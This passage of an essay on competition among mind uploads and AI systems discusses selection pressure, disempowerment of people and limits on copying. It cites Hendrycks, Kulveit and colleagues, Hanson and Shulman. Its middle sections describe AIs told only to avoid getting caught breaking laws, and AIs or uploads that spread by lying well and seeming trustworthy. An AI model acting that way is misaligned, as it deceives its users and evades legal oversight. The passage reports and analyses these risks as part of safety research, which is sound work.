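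The upload would therefore be tempted to simplify herself. She would begin by dropping the simulated body and the parts of her mind that interpret its senses, keeping only the sensory details she notices. Since she would still be slower than the AIs, she would buy some of their programs to replace her own ways of thinking. Moravec says the resulting mind could no longer be considered human in any sense.

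This admission is awkward for someone who recommended uploading so that people would not be left "staring stupidly" at cleverer machines. On his own account, an uploaded person can keep up with those machines only by becoming one of them. Nobody forces her to change, and she may approve of every step, but if she refuses she will run out of money for computing.

### When the rivals are AI systems

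Since AI will probably arrive before uploading, Moravec's mixed economy seems more likely than Hanson's economy of uploads. Much of what AI-safety researchers have written about competition among AI systems would then also apply to uploads.

Hendrycks argues that selection will favour selfish AIs, meaning AIs that behave in ways that spread their own kind at others' expense, whatever they intend. A company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a competitor tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to make more money, and other companies will copy it. An honest upload would have the same disadvantage as the law-abiding AI. She would keep the conscience she had as a human, but she could still lose contracts to an AI without one.

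However, customers also choose what to copy. People bred wolves into dogs by keeping the friendly ones, and a business that had been cheated once might pay extra for a worker it could trust. That preference would help honest uploads if customers could identify them. But Hendrycks points out that a product can spread by seeming useful, not only by being useful, and an upload that lied well could likewise spread by seeming trustworthy.

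He also denies that cooperation in nature offers much hope. Animals help relatives and those who can return the favour, but humans are less closely related to AIs than to cows, and would have little to offer once AIs were far more capable. Uploads would remember being human and might have biological children, which would give them a reason to care about us that an AI system would lack. But selection could weaken that attachment, because an upload who sent half her wages to her human daughter would have less to spend on copies of herself.

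Hendrycks adds that uncontrolled evolution would be bad for AIs too. Animals have evolved better claws and thicker shells over millions of years, often without ending up better off than their ancestors, and artificial minds could get stuck in similar arms races. Uploads could too, and might spend most of what they earned defending themselves from one another.

People could lose control even if nobody were selfish. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need them. US workers receive about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, so businesses mostly make what people want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did nearly all the work, businesses and governments could prosper while ignoring people, and any that held back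 from using AI would lose to rivals that used it.

An economy of uploads would do little to avoid this, even though uploads are people who both work and spend. In the example above, an upload would spend $10 of every $12 she earned on hardware, leaving $2 for anything she liked, so businesses would mostly build computers. If AI systems then took the uploads' jobs, the uploads would lose even their small influence over what businesses made.

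The argument also casts doubt on Hanson's view that people with a broad mix of investments could stop working and still get richer, as long as the law protected their property. Kulveit and colleagues observe that a state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Hanson argues that groups who live and trade together rarely rob one another. In his example, short people don't kill all the tall people because they have tall friends and because blond people might be targeted next. This reasoning is more convincing for uploads, who would need the same laws to protect their own property, than for AIs that might never need anything from us.

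Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain rich but control an ever smaller share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* finds it highly plausible that wages will fall that low in the long run, although better technology could keep them up for a while. An upload with savings might survive a fall in wages but would still be exposed to rising electricity prices.

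*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. A war, a shortage of chips or a popular revolt could stop it. An interruption would give people more time, but it wouldn't change what competition selected for once competition resumed.

### Whether people could prevent it

Limits on copying would address the problem directly, since selection has little effect if no upload can multiply faster than another. Even imperfect limits would help. If a tax cut the favoured type's advantage from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, its share would grow from one upload in 10,000 to only about one in 3,700 after 1,000 rounds. It would still reach two thirds after 10,000 rounds, so an imperfect limit would slow the takeover but would eventually have to be tightened.

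Hanson thinks a ban would only postpone the transition, because some country would allow uploading or people would do it in secret. He would rather tax uploads and copies moderately and compensate those who lost out. He also argues that delay would make things worse, since cheaper computers would let the first few dozen uploads fill almost every job before anyone else could compete.

Shulman sees rivalry between countries as the main obstacle, because he thinks an economy of uploads might double in size every few weeks. If two countries started with equal economies, and one doubled every four weeks while stricter laws held the other to doubling every eight, the first would be about 90 times larger after a year. The second could then hardly keep its laws for long. These growth rates are very speculative, since factories and power stations take time to build. While each upload needs thousands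 of advanced chips, governments could enforce a limit by tracking the chips, but this would become much harder once an upload could run on a single machine in a private home.

Countries could therefore try to settle the rules before there were many uploads. Shulman suggests choosing the first ones for their benevolence and testing them thoroughly. He also thinks superorganisms could make treaties easier to enforce. Two states that distrusted each other could form inspection teams from copies loyal to each side, let them look anywhere, and then return them to a saved state so that they carried no secrets home. A state could use the same methods to staff a police force whose members never changed their minds, with one officer for every citizen. Shulman accepts that such a force might protect a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent tyranny. Early rules would be hard to undo, which would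 make good rules more valuable but bad ones disastrous.

An upload who owned enough capital could keep her friends, her sense of humor and her simulated garden without winning the competition, even as other lineages outgrew hers. Hanson describes the descendants of people who decline to be copied as "a rich but marginalized lineage". Such an upload would have a good life as long as the majority kept respecting her property and didn't push the price of energy beyond her means.

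The remaining reply is that competition couldn't remove consciousness, because a mind without it would be worse at its job. Consciousness may be part of how people deal with new situations, and Mandelbaum doubts that an upload without feelings would want to do anything. If so, Bostrom's outsourcing would stop before it replaced the parts of the mind that consciousness depends on. But human brains planning with the help of consciousness doesn't show that every good planner must. Functionalists can't rule out the danger either, because their claim that an exact copy of a brain's organization would be conscious doesn't cover a mind that has replaced much of that organization with purchased software.

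Even if the reply is correct, it implies only that uploads would stay conscious, not that they would be happy. Rest and friendship might survive because miserable people work badly, but selection would preserve them only to the extent that they made uploads more productive. If fear of deletion motivated workers better than enjoyment did, selection would favor conscious uploads who were afraid.
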